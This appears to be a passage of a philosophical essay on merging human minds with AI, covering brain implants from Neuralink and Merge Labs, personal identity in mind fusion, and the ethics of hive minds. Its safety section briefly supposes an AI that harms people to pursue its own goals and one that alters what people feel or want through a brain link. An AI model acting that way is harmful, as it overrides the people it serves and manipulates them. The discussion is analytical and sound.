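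Altman's idea of merging is far looser than Kurzweil's. It could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the process had already begun, because phones control people, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. He admitted that he had become extremely addicted to the internet himself. In all these examples, people lose some of their own judgement, and so some of their individuality. Altman did not explain why the later stages of merging would be better, which he needed to do if these are the early stages of the best case.

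Hudson (2017), in *We're not in The Merge*, denied that the merge had started and pointed out that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. Human intelligence might be worth very little to a far more intelligent system, and Altman himself wrote that AI might consider the differences between humans and bonobos barely worth discussing.

His public tone has since softened. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reported. On 1 May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this with the 2017 essay. The two statements are consistent if merging counts as augmentation, but augmenting a person becomes hard to distinguish from replacing one if the artificial part ends up doing nearly all the thinking.

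### What the companies had built by late 2026

Neuralink's results so far are medical. A surgical robot inserts threads of electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns the signals for an intended movement into computer commands. Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became the first person to receive the implant in January 2024. Before the operation he had to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth, according to Vance's *LIFE* cover story, also called *The Merge*. Afterwards he could move a cursor by thinking about it.

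Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which collects the company's figures, reports that several participants have controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, about average for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The company says the device has caused no serious adverse events, although threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after his surgery. Other teams have had comparable success without talking about merging with AI. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant with a spinal cord injury who reached 22 words a minute on a different system, with fewer than 2% of words wrong.

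Ten bits per second is an enormous gain for someone who cannot use their hands, but it would be no gain for a healthy person, because it is the bottom of Sandberg's estimated range for speech and body language.

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start LINK, a late-stage ("pivotal") trial that could support an application to sell its brain implant. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible. More than thirty people had already taken part in Neuralink's studies. Silverman stressed in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant, and that the device does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

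The closest Neuralink had come to merging anyone with AI was a prototype it tested with one man in his home. He used his implant to phone his wife in a synthetic voice and to instruct an AI agent based on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's own AI company. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) noted that the company had published no figures on how fast or reliable this was. The man sends commands to the AI through his implant, as other people do with a keyboard, and the AI carries them out on a computer. Vance writes of Arbaugh having AI "fused right into his brain", but neither man's implant does that.

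The forecasts are much grander than the results so far. Neuralink has said it will not stop until it has a whole-brain interface, and spoke of "new dimensions of human potential" when it raised $650 million in 2025, according to Medical Design & Development's *Neuralink, Elon Musk's Brain Implant Startup, Raises $650 Million*. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that Neuralink plans to implant healthy people by 2030. After the second operation, Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the record for transmission speed "by orders of magnitude". Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* mentions that a Stanford team had reached 3.7 bits per second in 2017. The speed in early 2026 was just over ten bits per second, roughly a threefold improvement in nine years if the tests are comparable.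 The implant also has far fewer electrodes than would probably be needed to join a mind to anything.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, had much less to show. It announced itself on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), and OpenAI was among the investors. It hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, and said it was thinking "in decades rather than years". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* described it as still in early research. UNIAN reported that the company was already testing patients with brain injuries, but neither Observer nor OpenAI mentioned such tests. UNIAN also reported that Altman would not want an implant in his own head, though he would like to think of a question and have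 ChatGPT answer it.

In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, which wants to send magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Subsense had raised $27 million, was experimenting on mice, and showed visitors a cap that did not work. These ventures are evidence that investors take merging seriously. The only relevant results in people come from Neuralink, and they show that software can read a patient's intended movements.

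### The slowest part of a fast mind

If this engineering succeeds and somebody merges with an AI, the two parts of the new mind might think at very different speeds, because electronics can switch far faster than neurons can fire.

Suppose a problem takes 100,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and each step takes the AI a millisecond or the human brain a second. The AI alone would finish in 100 seconds. The table shows how long a merged mind would take, depending on how many of the steps the human part does.

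| Steps taken by the human part | Human time | AI time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one in ten) | 10,000 seconds | 90 seconds | 2 hours 48 minutes |
| 100 (one in a thousand) | 100 seconds | 99.9 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 1 | 1 second | 100 seconds | 1 minute 41 seconds |

If the human part of a merged mind takes one step in ten, the merged mind is about a hundred times slower than the AI alone. If the human part takes only one step in total, it barely slows the AI down but also contributes almost nothing.

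Faster AI makes the mismatch worse. If the AI's steps took a microsecond, it could solve the problem alone in a tenth of a second. A merged mind whose human part took a hundred steps would still need 100 seconds, so the division of labour that doubled the time with the slower AI would now multiply it by a thousand. Musk's bandwidth argument doesn't address this delay, because a better implant would only shorten the time it takes to send the human part's result, not the second it spends thinking at each step.

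Counting steps is a poor measure of control, though. A taxi passenger decides where to go without doing any of the driving, and a human who took only one step could use it to choose the goal. The AI could also do other work while it waited for her. But someone who sets a goal usually wants to know when things are going wrong, and most judgements worth making take longer than a second. Even if she objects within a second, the AI has taken another thousand steps by then, unless it stopped to wait for her, in which case she has delayed it again.

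In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gave other reasons to doubt that implants would lead to much greater intelligence. Healthy people would risk infection and bleeding for benefits they could mostly get from devices outside the body. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second. People are limited by how fast they can make sense of that data, so sending more would not help unless the rest of the brain improved as well. Improving all of it would take something like an artificial whole brain. Anyone who could build that would already have human-level AI and would not need to implant it.

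Bostrom accepted that a brain might slowly learn to work with an implant, as Sotala and Valpola expect with an exocortex. But this learning would make the implant easier to use without making neurons faster.

### Moving into the faster part

Kurzweil replies that the person eventually moves from the slow part to the fast one. At first her neurons carry out the hundred steps. The artificial part gradually learns to carry them out as she would, but in milliseconds, until nothing has to wait for her brain. If a person is a pattern, she is now running on the faster hardware, so she doesn't slow the system down and isn't left without control over it.

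This would solve the speed problem, but only if the artificial part becomes the person and doesn't just learn to do her job. If a senator's speechwriter imitates her so well that she stops reading the drafts, her speeches still sound like her and perhaps improve, but nobody would say that she has moved into the speechwriter. Kurzweil would presumably reply that his artificial part takes over the processes in the brain, whereas the speechwriter only copies their output. Taking over those processes would require a device much harder to build than one that decodes intended movements. Scientific American reports that the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued that a faithful upload might have to include every connection between neurons and possibly every atom. Even a successful transfer might not save the person, since the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that this kind of merging may kill her.

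The reply also changes what the advocates are offering. They first promised that people could keep up with AI, but to answer the speed problem, they have to say that the human brain will no longer take part in the process. Kurzweil is content with that, but someone who agreed to merge because she wanted her own brain to keep mattering might not be.

### Would merging make AI safer?

Altman wants humans and AI to be one team, but teams depend on shared aims, and a brain-computer link only carries signals. Connecting an AI to people's brains would not give it better goals, so an AI that would harm people to achieve its own goals would still be dangerous. People would be reasonably safe from an AI that already cares about them, whether they merge with it or not. Merging would help most with an AI that is willing to do what people want but often misunderstands them, since it could check its guesses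 against their brain activity.

Even then, the brain activity has to be interpreted. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects this to be done by AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. A user would see at once if such a system moved a cursor to the wrong place, but she might not notice if it completed her half-formed opinion wrongly, because a fluent guess could feel like her own thought.

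Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues more modestly that people may need a "fusion of man and machine" to keep their collective grasp on the world. This seems to me the strongest safety argument for merging, because people can't supervise systems they don't understand. But the argument works only if the human part still makes its own judgements, because otherwise the AI is mostly supervising itself.

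The order of events is also a problem, because very capable AI may arrive before people can merge with it. Kurzweil expects AI to pass for human sixteen years before the singularity, and Merge Labs is planning over decades. OpenAI expects AI to speed up the research, and a takeoff might speed it up enormously. But people would then be relying on very capable AI to design the devices that go in their heads. They would need good reason to trust that AI before they merged, so merging could not be what made it trustworthy.

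Technology for reading brain signals is improving. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink now trains its software on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings. In one experiment, engineers moved a model from one participant to another, leaving 99% of it unchanged, and it still outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. This suggests that software trained on some people's brains will need less training for the next person, at least for signals about movement. That could shorten setup for patients.

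An AI that can read a person's brain might learn things she would rather keep private, and if it can also write to her brain, it might change what she sees, feels or wants. Neuralink's current implants only read, but the company is also working on restoring sight, which requires a device that sends signals into the brain. A PC Gamer writer feared that software people neither understand nor control would come to dominate their brains.

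Altman wrote in 2017 that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. At the Subsense event in 2026, Kurzweil described smartphones as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. That barrier also gives people some protection, since Altman could at least leave his phone in another room.

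## Would a person survive merging with another mind?

Sotala and Valpola imagine two people, Albert and Bob, who connect their brains so closely that they become a single mind, Albob. Albob might remember both men's weddings and control both bodies. Their families would want to know whether Albert and Bob were still alive.

This question arises only if a merger leaves one mind where there used to be two. It doesn't arise for the Hogan twins, because everybody who met them thought they were two people.

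### Why Albert and Bob can't both be Albob

Numerical identity works like equality in arithmetic. If Albert is Albob, the merged person, and Bob is also Albob, then Albert is Bob. But Albert and Bob were two people before they merged, since they could have been in different cities at the same time. So at most one of them can be Albob.

Many philosophers think that psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits, makes someone the same person over time. According to Sotala and Valpola, some versions of this view suggest that Albob "now really is both Albert and Bob". If "is" means numerical identity, those versions contradict themselves. Other versions avoid the contradiction by allowing only one candidate. In *Personal Identity* (1971), the philosopher Derek Parfit sketched a rule of this kind, under which an earlier and a later person are the same if they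 are psychologically continuous and nobody else alive at the same time as one of them is psychologically continuous with the other. Albert and Bob each meet the first condition but not the second, because both are continuous with Albob. Parfit did not claim that every case of survival must satisfy this rule, but anyone who treats it as a requirement has to conclude that neither man is Albob.

Some answers to the families depend on the merger involving only two people. In a useful second case, Albert joins a collective of a million people who already think as a single mind.

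### Have both of them died?

The simplest answer is that Albert and Bob have ceased to exist and Albob is somebody new. This is logically consistent, but suppose that Bob had never existed, and that an engineer had made up his life story and written it into Albert's brain, along with some new tastes and habits. Albert would wake up with many false memories and a changed character, but most people would say he was still Albert. His mind might be exactly like Albob's, so it is hard to see why he should survive in this case and die in the other merely because the new memories had once been somebody's.

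A defender could reply that Albert dies because he changes too much, and that the engineer would have killed him too. That is consistent, but Albert's survival then depends on how much of him is left and no longer on whether he has a rival.

Mergers might also be reversible, as Sotala and Valpola expected with a direct link. If merging had killed Albert and Bob, then cutting the link would either bring them back to life or leave two new people with their bodies and their memories of childhood. Perhaps people can stop existing and start again. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a gold watch that lay in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. On one view, there was no watch during that month, yet he got the same watch back. Still, if Albert and Bob merged for an hour, few people would say that they had been dead for that hour.

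It is easier to believe that Albert has died if he joins the collective. Over the years, the collective might spread what he knew among its other members and use his brain for different work. If he then asked to leave, there might be nothing left of him to reassemble.

### Does the larger contributor survive?

Another answer is that Albob is whichever man contributed more. This adapts what Chalmers calls a closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as the later being most closely related to them. If Albob has Albert's temper, politics and sense of humour, and little from Bob except a knowledge of chemistry, it is natural to say that Albert survived and learned some chemistry.

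The problem arises when the contributions are nearly equal. If Albert supplies 51% of Albob, he lives and Bob dies, but if he supplies 49%, he dies and Bob lives. Parfit used a similar range of cases, the Combined Spectrum, to argue that such sharp lines are not credible. In these cases, surgeons replace some proportion of Parfit's cells with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. After the smallest operation, he has a few of her memories and enjoys acting. After the largest, nothing of him is left, and the person who wakes up is a replica of Garbo. If identity is all or nothing, then somewhere in the range a few more cells make the difference between his living and dying, and no experiment could find where. Parfit concluded that in the middle of the range it is an empty question whether the person who wakes up is him, because someone who knows what has been kept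 and what has been replaced already knows everything there is to know.

Possible Albobs similarly range from almost entirely Albert to almost entirely Bob, and the rule requires a sharp line somewhere in that range.

The rule gives stranger results when more people merge. If a million people merged and contributed equally, there would be no largest contributor. If one woman contributed slightly more than anyone else, she would survive as the whole collective and the other 999,999 people would die. But the rule works well when Albert joins an existing collective. The collective supplies nearly all of the resulting mind, so it survives and he does not.

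### Two bodies and one mind

Some philosophers, probably most famously Eric Olson, think a person is a human animal and survives as long as that animal is alive. This is a minority view. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 17% accepted or leaned towards a biological theory of identity and 34% a psychological one.

On this view, nobody has died. Albert's and Bob's bodies both still breathe and digest, so there are two animals and therefore two people. The contradiction disappears because Albob is a mind that the two men share, not a third person with whom they might be identical. But this solution requires a person to be a whole animal. If a person were a brain, both men's brains would now be parts of Albob's, and each man would again have an equal claim to be Albob.

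On this answer, Albert keeps his numerical identity but is no longer separate from Bob. He would be alive in the same sense as a man in a permanent coma, although his body would still walk about, and any thoughts he had would also be Bob's. The answer also depends on how they merge. If their bodies grew into one, there would no longer be two animals, and if they merged as uploads, there would be none.

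This verdict doesn't change if Albert joins the collective. He survives as long as his body does, even if the collective uses it only for manual labor. By this standard, the Borg could absorb everyone on Earth without anyone ceasing to exist. Someone who is thinking of merging and asks "Will I survive?" probably wants to know more than whether their body will stay alive, though that doesn't refute the theory.

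### Surviving to a degree

Parfit thought survival need not be all or nothing. In his 1971 example of fusion, two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and a single person wakes up. That person could keep every memory from both lives. People normally say they can remember only their own experiences, so Parfit used a more neutral term, "q-memory". A q-memory seems like a memory and comes from a real experience in the way memories normally do, but the experience may have been somebody else's. If both people had married before the fusion, the person who wakes up would q-remember both weddings.

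Two people's characters are harder to combine than their memories. Parfit imagined that he liked the architect Palladio and planned to visit Venice, and that he was about to fuse with someone who liked the painter Giotto and planned to visit Padua. The resulting person could have both tastes and make both trips. But if Parfit hated red hair and always voted Labour, and the other person loved red hair and always voted Conservative, the resulting person would be indifferent to red hair and have no fixed party loyalty.

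Parfit gave two reasons not to regard fusion as death. Many people welcome treatments that change some of their characteristics and desires, and he thought only the very self-satisfied would call such changes dying. Two people could also choose each other as carefully as a couple about to marry, perhaps after a "trial fusion". He concluded that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, and that what matters in survival can therefore come in degrees.

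The comparison with marriage leaves out what most people would fear about fusion, because a husband and wife still have separate experiences. Suppose that Albob will have toothache tomorrow. Albert wants to know whether he will feel it, and "to some degree" is not much of an answer. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, accepted that it makes no sense to say that a future pain would be partly his. Discussing people whose brain cells had been partly replaced, he instead called the question empty. He compared it to asking whether a club that stops meeting and starts again years later, with the same name and rules, is the same club. We can ask this, but there is no hidden fact to discover.

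Whether this is a good reply depends on what a person is. If Albert has a soul, or something else separate from his brain and his experiences, there could be a fact about whether it will feel the toothache. If he consists only of a brain, a body and a connected series of experiences, it is hard to say what the missing fact would be. Parfit thought there was no evidence for such souls and much evidence against them. But he admitted that his belief in a deeper fact returned whenever he forgot the arguments, that fusion "raises many doubts", and that he had given it "little more than a glance".

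Parfit's view gives Albert a reason to ask what would be left of him instead of whether he would still exist. That seems the right question if there are no souls, and its answer is very different in the two cases. Parfit distinguished psychological continuity from connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. Each of us is continuous with the small child we once were, but may be only weakly connected to them. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more.

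Albert would be strongly connected to Albob, who would have all of his memories and perhaps half of his character. The collective could also keep all of his memories, but mixed with those of a million other people. If it recalled one random memory per second from a million lives of equal length, one of Albert's would come up about every eleven and a half days. His plans and opinions would have even less effect, since other people's would cancel most of them out. Parfit's point about treatments no longer helps, because people who welcome a treatment expect to keep most of their character. So on this view Albert would survive to a fair degree as Albob and hardly at all as the collective.

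If people merged and separated regularly, even describing survival as a matter of degree might not be much use. Parfit imagined beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. After enough years, everyone alive might be descended in this way from everyone alive at some earlier date. "One of my ancestral selves" would then apply to too many people to be informative, and "I" would cover only six months.

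### Overlapping people

The philosopher David Lewis accepted much of what Parfit said about psychological continuity but wanted to keep the ordinary belief that identity matters. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) defended his view that when one person appears to divide into two, there were two people all along. They shared the earlier part of their lives, like two roads that follow the same route before they fork.

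The same idea applies to fusion, with Albert and Bob as two roads that join. Neither is identical with Albob, who is only the stretch they share, so both can survive without contradiction. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, denied that Lewis could reconcile their views in this way. The proposal also implies, oddly, that two people speak whenever Albob says "I'm hungry". Albob's experience would be the same if Albert and Bob had died and one new person had taken their place. Lewis's account gives a consistent way to count people, but Albert would learn nothing new from it about what lay ahead of him. In the collective, a million people would share one stretch of road, though it would be part of Albert's road only if his connections to it were strong enough.

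The philosopher Luke Roelofs takes overlap more literally in *Combining Minds* (2019), which argues that one conscious subject could be made up of others, each of which still has experiences. In a talk based on joint work with Roelofs, Sebo distinguished networked minds from combined minds. Networked minds pass mental states directly to one another, as when one puts an experience into another's memory. Combined minds share the very same states, either because they overlap or because one is built out of others. A mild example is two friends on a walk, whose separate intentions to walk together make up a shared intention. If Albob is a combined mind, Albert and Bob might still exist as parts of him.

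Sebo borrowed an idea from Daniel Dennett to explain how there could be selves at several levels. Dennett thinks a self is a useful fiction that helps to explain what someone does, much as a centre of gravity is a useful fiction that helps to predict when something will fall over. An arm has a centre of gravity, and so do the person it belongs to and a pile of people, all at the same time. If selves are similar, Albert, Bob and Albob could all be selves at once.

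By that test, Albert's survival depends less on the number of people than on how they are connected. If a direct link left only one train of thought, mentioning Albert would not help explain anything Albob did, and Albert would no longer exist. Exocortices might let several trains of thought continue side by side. Albert could then survive in a collective of a million people if some of its thinking was still recognisably his.

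But Albert wants to know whether anybody will be there, and he might not care whether it is useful to call part of the collective "Albert". If minds literally combined in the way Roelofs defends, somebody would be there. Whether minds could combine this way depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and Sebo did not try to settle that.

### Merging with a machine

If Albert merged with an AI that was not conscious and had no identity of its own, there would be no second person, so the contradiction would not arise. Albert might still change so much that he did not survive. If the AI did count as a person, it would contribute far more than Albert to the kind of merger Kurzweil hopes for.

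Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that merging with AI may kill the person who attempts it. She mainly disputes the view that a person is a pattern, which is Kurzweil's reason for expecting to survive. One problem is that patterns can be copied, for example by a scan that leaves the original brain intact. Schneider and Mandik add in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future* that an upload could run in several places at once, and at most one of the copies could plausibly be the original person.

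A defender of the pattern view can add that a pattern preserves a person only if there is just one copy of it. But then Dave's survival as DigiDave depends on whether somebody destroys BioDave, which is as odd as Albert dying because Bob's memories were real.

Schneider's other problem is more serious for merging. If a person is a pattern, a large enough change to it should replace that person with someone else, and enhancement is meant to bring large changes. A faithful upload would at least keep the pattern, but in a mind that was nearly all AI, Albert's old pattern might be a small and unimportant part. The theory that was supposed to reassure him would then imply that he was probably gone. People who recommend merging should at least explain how much change he could survive.

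Mandik is more hopeful than Schneider about uploading. He suggests that a mind might be abstract, like the story in a novel, which is still one story even if a publisher prints a thousand copies. Schneider replies that abstract things have no location, never change and cause nothing, whereas minds exist in time and make things happen. She says a mind is at best one particular run of a program, which is a physical process. This is a good reason not to identify Albert with a program, but it does not show that he would die if the hardware changed, because a physical process can sometimes continue while its parts are replaced.

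Chalmers uses that possibility in his argument for gradual replacement. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job, so none of the original is left after a hundred months. It seems absurd that any one month's operation could kill him. If the steps were made small enough, anyone who insisted that one did would have to say that replacing a single neuron can end a person's life. If Dave also stays conscious throughout, he has a single continuous stream of consciousness, which Chalmers regards as extremely strong evidence that he survives. Chalmers then imagines faster versions that take hours or minutes, and sees no difference in principle. He was unsure whether a person could survive having the whole brain replaced at once, but reasonably confident that a person could survive the gradual process.

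The argument is persuasive for Dave because each new part does what the old one did, so his mind stays the same, but merging with an AI is supposed to change Albert's mind. If the small steps may also change his memories and character, the same reasoning would show that Parfit survives as Greta Garbo, which he plainly does not. Chalmers thinks that someone could survive even a complete redesign of their mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. That would guarantee an unbroken chain and might protect Albert from a sudden death, but the mind at the end might have very little in common with him. Parfit imagined beings who reproduce by dividing, and said their remote descendants were as distant from their ancestor as he was from his own great-great-grandson.

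Schneider and Mandik also question whether the replacement parts would work. Silicon might be unable to support consciousness, so a silicon part might not do everything the neurons did. They expect that a patient who lost some aspect of consciousness would usually notice or behave strangely, as people with certain brain injuries do. If engineers failed for many years to make parts that avoided this, it would be some evidence that silicon was unsuitable. Chalmers argues that if the parts were perfect duplicates, a patient whose consciousness was fading would keep insisting that nothing had changed, which he finds very hard to believe. So he disagrees with Schneider and Mandik mainly about whether anyone could make such duplicates.

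### Is it worth the risk?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that people should refuse to upload even if they think it would probably work. He modelled his argument, in *Humanity's End* (2010), on Pascal's wager about belief in God. If a computer cannot be conscious, uploading is suicide. If it can be, someone who refuses to upload misses some benefits but still has a good life, because a society that could upload people would presumably also have excellent medicine. Agar thought the extra benefits could not justify the risk of death.

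The strength of the wager depends on the alternatives. Suppose Albert could expect another 100 good years in his own body or 1,000 as an upload, and he values every year equally. Uploading would be the better bet unless it had more than a 90% chance of killing him. If the uploaded life were worth only 110 such years, he should refuse if the risk were above about 9%. If he were going to die next week anyway, he would risk almost nothing by uploading. Agar's conclusion is most convincing for healthy people who can live well without uploading.

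Mark Walker's reply to worries about uploading relies on the difference between a type and a token. Burning a copy of *Emma* destroys that copy (a token), but the novel (the type) survives. Walker accepts that uploading destroys the token person, but says it saves the type, and that this may be worth the loss. His reply is less useful to someone who wants to merge. An upload of Albert would be another copy of Albert, whereas Albob would be more like a new novel that used chapters from two old ones.

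Mandik has also suggested that people who bet on surviving, an attitude he calls "metaphysical daring", would leave more copies of themselves than cautious people and so do better in Darwinian terms. They might well become more common, but that would not be evidence that any of them had survived, because a false belief about survival would spread just as quickly if it led people to make copies.

### Why nobody can just ask Albob

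Carrying out a merger and asking the resulting person who he is would give us no reason to prefer one theory over another, because each predicts the same answer. Sotala and Valpola think that Albob may well feel like both Albert and Bob whichever theory is true, because he remembers doing what each of them did. He would feel this way if Albert and Bob had died and a new person had inherited their memories, and also if only Albert had survived, with Bob's memories added to his own.

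Parfit's account of q-memory explains how Albob could be mistaken. Albert remembers his wedding from the inside, and the memory seems to include the fact that he is the person who got married. According to Parfit, people add that assumption automatically. It is safe in ordinary life because nobody has q-memories of other people's experiences, but it would not be safe after a merger. Parfit thought that people who knew they could q-remember other lives would be more careful and say, "Someone—probably I—did that."

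Parfit's best-known example shows how convincing a false report could be. A machine on Earth scans a traveller's brain and body, destroys them, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. The replica steps out convinced that he has made the journey. In the survey that Chalmers cites, 38% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% towards the view that he dies. In a second version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. The replica has the same memories and could feel just as sure that he was the man who entered the machine, even though that man is still on Earth, talking to him over a video link.

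In such cases, Parfit wrote, "who someone is cannot be shown by who he thinks he is". The same problem affects gradual replacement, because a replacement who was not Dave would still say that everything seemed the same. Chalmers is probably right that most people would come to accept gradual replacement as survival once their friends and relatives had been through it and said this. But the case for Dave's survival has to rest on the argument about small steps and continuous consciousness.

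Albob could still usefully report whether he was in pain, whether he was glad to have merged, and whether he felt torn between Albert's plans and Bob's. A trial fusion could therefore show Albert whether he and Bob were compatible. If surgeons then separated them and Albert said he had been there the whole time, his memories could not confirm it, because he would have the same memories if he had ceased to exist when the fusion began and come back when it ended.

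## Would life as part of a merged mind be worse?

Albert might be certain that he would survive as part of Albob and still refuse to merge, because he expected to hate it. Danaher and Petersen think a hive mind might be good to belong to, and that the bleak picture most people get from the Borg is misleading. They present it as one of several desirable futures, not as the best one, and don't expect to convert anybody. Danaher announced the paper on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society (New Paper)* (2020), where he invited "discussion, criticism (or even ridicule)". The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued against him in *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (2021), an exchange in the "Great Debates" series of the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*.

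Danaher and Petersen say they are defending the extreme kind of hive mind, whose members have dissolved into the whole. But several of their replies to critics work only for milder kinds, in which the members are still separate people.

### What follows from moral change

Danaher and Petersen infer from past changes in morality that people today should expect some of their own moral views to be mistaken, and should be willing to consider and try other ways of living. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s, for example, probably approved of slavery and colonial rule, thought women should not have men's legal rights, favoured judicial torture and found homosexuality abhorrent. Very few people would openly defend any of this now. The importance that Western liberal societies attach to the individual could also be mistaken. It is fairly recent and local, having developed in Europe over several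 centuries. Early Greek societies put the family and the state first, and many Buddhists deny that there is a self of the usual Western kind.

This argument shows only that merging deserves consideration, and Danaher and Petersen themselves call it a warm-up. The same reasoning would make us open to bringing back duels. Danaher and Petersen accept that an open mind needs standards, so they propose judging hive minds by goods people already recognise, such as intimacy, impartiality and meaning. Considering a hive mind is also much safer than trying one, because the experiment might be irreversible.

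Their historical examples don't support their case much either. The abolition of slavery, legal rights for women and the end of judicial torture all gave more protection to individuals who had been sacrificed to other people's purposes. If past moral change is a guide, it suggests people should take individuals more seriously. Opposition to slavery was once recent and local too, and nobody thinks that was a reason to give it up.

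### Intimacy

People value love and friendship partly because these bring two minds close together, but some barrier always remains. Danaher and Petersen quote the writer Ernest Becker, who thought that for most people even sex was "simply a joining of exteriors". Danaher and Petersen imagine a button implanted on the skull that lets a woman at a party silently tell her husband that she needs to leave. Later versions would carry sights, touch and emotions, so that he could feel how much she wanted to go. If the couple came to share all their experiences, no barrier would remain.

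An obvious objection is that intimacy needs two people. Danaher and Petersen reply that members of a milder hive mind could keep some sense of being individuals, even if they felt a much stronger union. For the extreme kind of hive mind, they say that people who seek intimacy are trying to get behind each other's exteriors, and that this aim doesn't imply any point at which to stop.

The reply about milder hive minds is good, but it defends only minds whose members remain distinct. The other reply is weaker, because people can defeat an aim by pursuing it far enough. A woman who wants to know her husband better also wants to have a husband. If they become a single mind, that mind has no spouse and might well be lonely. Danaher had made a similar point himself in *Morality and the Separateness of Persons* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), where he wrote that "there is no sharing" if only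 one experiencer is left.

Even a mild link between minds would have a drawback. *When two become one* lists the loss of mental privacy among the possible harms of brain-to-brain interfaces. Danaher and Petersen expect encryption and detailed settings to control who can send messages to whom. That would keep strangers out, but a marriage may also depend on one partner not noticing every moment of irritation in the other.

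### Solving problems

Danaher and Petersen claim that an untrained chimpanzee would outlive an untrained human in the wild every time, because people rely on tools and techniques that others developed. They think this dependence is growing. Scientific breakthroughs now tend to need large teams, some papers have no single author who understands the whole, and the same research effort seems to yield less than it used to. People who want to keep solving hard problems may therefore have to think together ever more closely, until their teams deserve to be called hive minds.

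Danaher and Petersen argue that finding a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it, which answers a possible objection that achievements have little value unless individuals achieve them. They are right, but their argument is a poor reason to join a hive mind, because a patient benefits from the cure whether or not she belongs to the hive mind that found it. At most, she has a reason to hope that other people will merge.

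The argument also supports only rational unity, because researchers who share a plan don't need to feel each other's pain. A collective that suffered from groupthink might do worse research than a laboratory whose members often disagree, and in a takeoff a superintelligence might find the cure without anyone merging.

### Impartiality and shared pain

Morality often requires people not to favour themselves, and most of us are bad at this. Danaher and Petersen attribute much of this failure to the belief that each person is a separate, lasting individual. Parfit came to think this belief was largely mistaken, and wrote that he had felt imprisoned in a glass tunnel but now lived "in the open air". Some Buddhist philosophers also trace greed, pride and jealousy to attachment to a self. In a hive mind, everyone would be part of the same being, which Danaher and Petersen describe as a perfected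 form of impartial altruism. But they accept that individualism also supports virtues such as courage and responsibility, and that someone who never gives it up can live a good life.

It is doubtful that merging minds would produce altruism. Someone who rubs their aching foot is not being generous to it. A mind made from a million people might look after its parts for the same reason, and still be as selfish as anyone else towards outsiders. Stapledon's fictional communal worlds, for example, attacked their neighbours. Parfit also came to feel less separate from other people by thinking about personal identity, without the risks of brain surgery.

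A temporary link could make a more convincing moral difference. Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, sums up the aim of the British transhumanist philosopher David Pearce as a civilisation of super longevity, super intelligence and super happiness. In a posting collected on HedWeb, Pearce tells a correspondent who is sceptical about the suffering of wild animals that he hopes the scepticism is right. He mentions reversible thalamic bridges as a way to find out. These would be like the Hogan twins' connection, except that people could undo them.

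If such a bridge worked, shared experience would be moral progress in a straightforward sense. A farmer who wondered whether his pigs were suffering could connect himself to one and feel what it felt, and then he could no longer sincerely say that he didn't know. He might still not care, but if he had to stay connected, he would have a selfish reason to improve the pig's conditions. The benefit depends on the farmer being separate again afterwards, because somebody has to remember what the pig's life was like and decide what to do about it, so it doesn't require a hive mind or even a lasting merger.

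### Meaning, and a longer life

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life meaningful. Some say satisfaction, others say achieving something of objective value, such as finding truth or creating beauty, and others require both. Danaher and Petersen follow the philosopher Baptiste Le Bihan in arguing that a life could be meaningful in any of these senses without a single, separate self. A hive mind could be satisfied and could discover truths. It might even have an advantage if Robert Nozick was right that people find meaning by going beyond their own limits and becoming part of something larger.

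This makes it plausible that a hive mind's existence could be meaningful, but people deciding whether to join want to know whether their own lives would be. A mason who helps build a cathedral is part of something larger than himself, and he is still there to appreciate it. If he had dissolved into a collective of masons, the collective might be proud of the cathedral, but no individual mason would have gone beyond his own limits.

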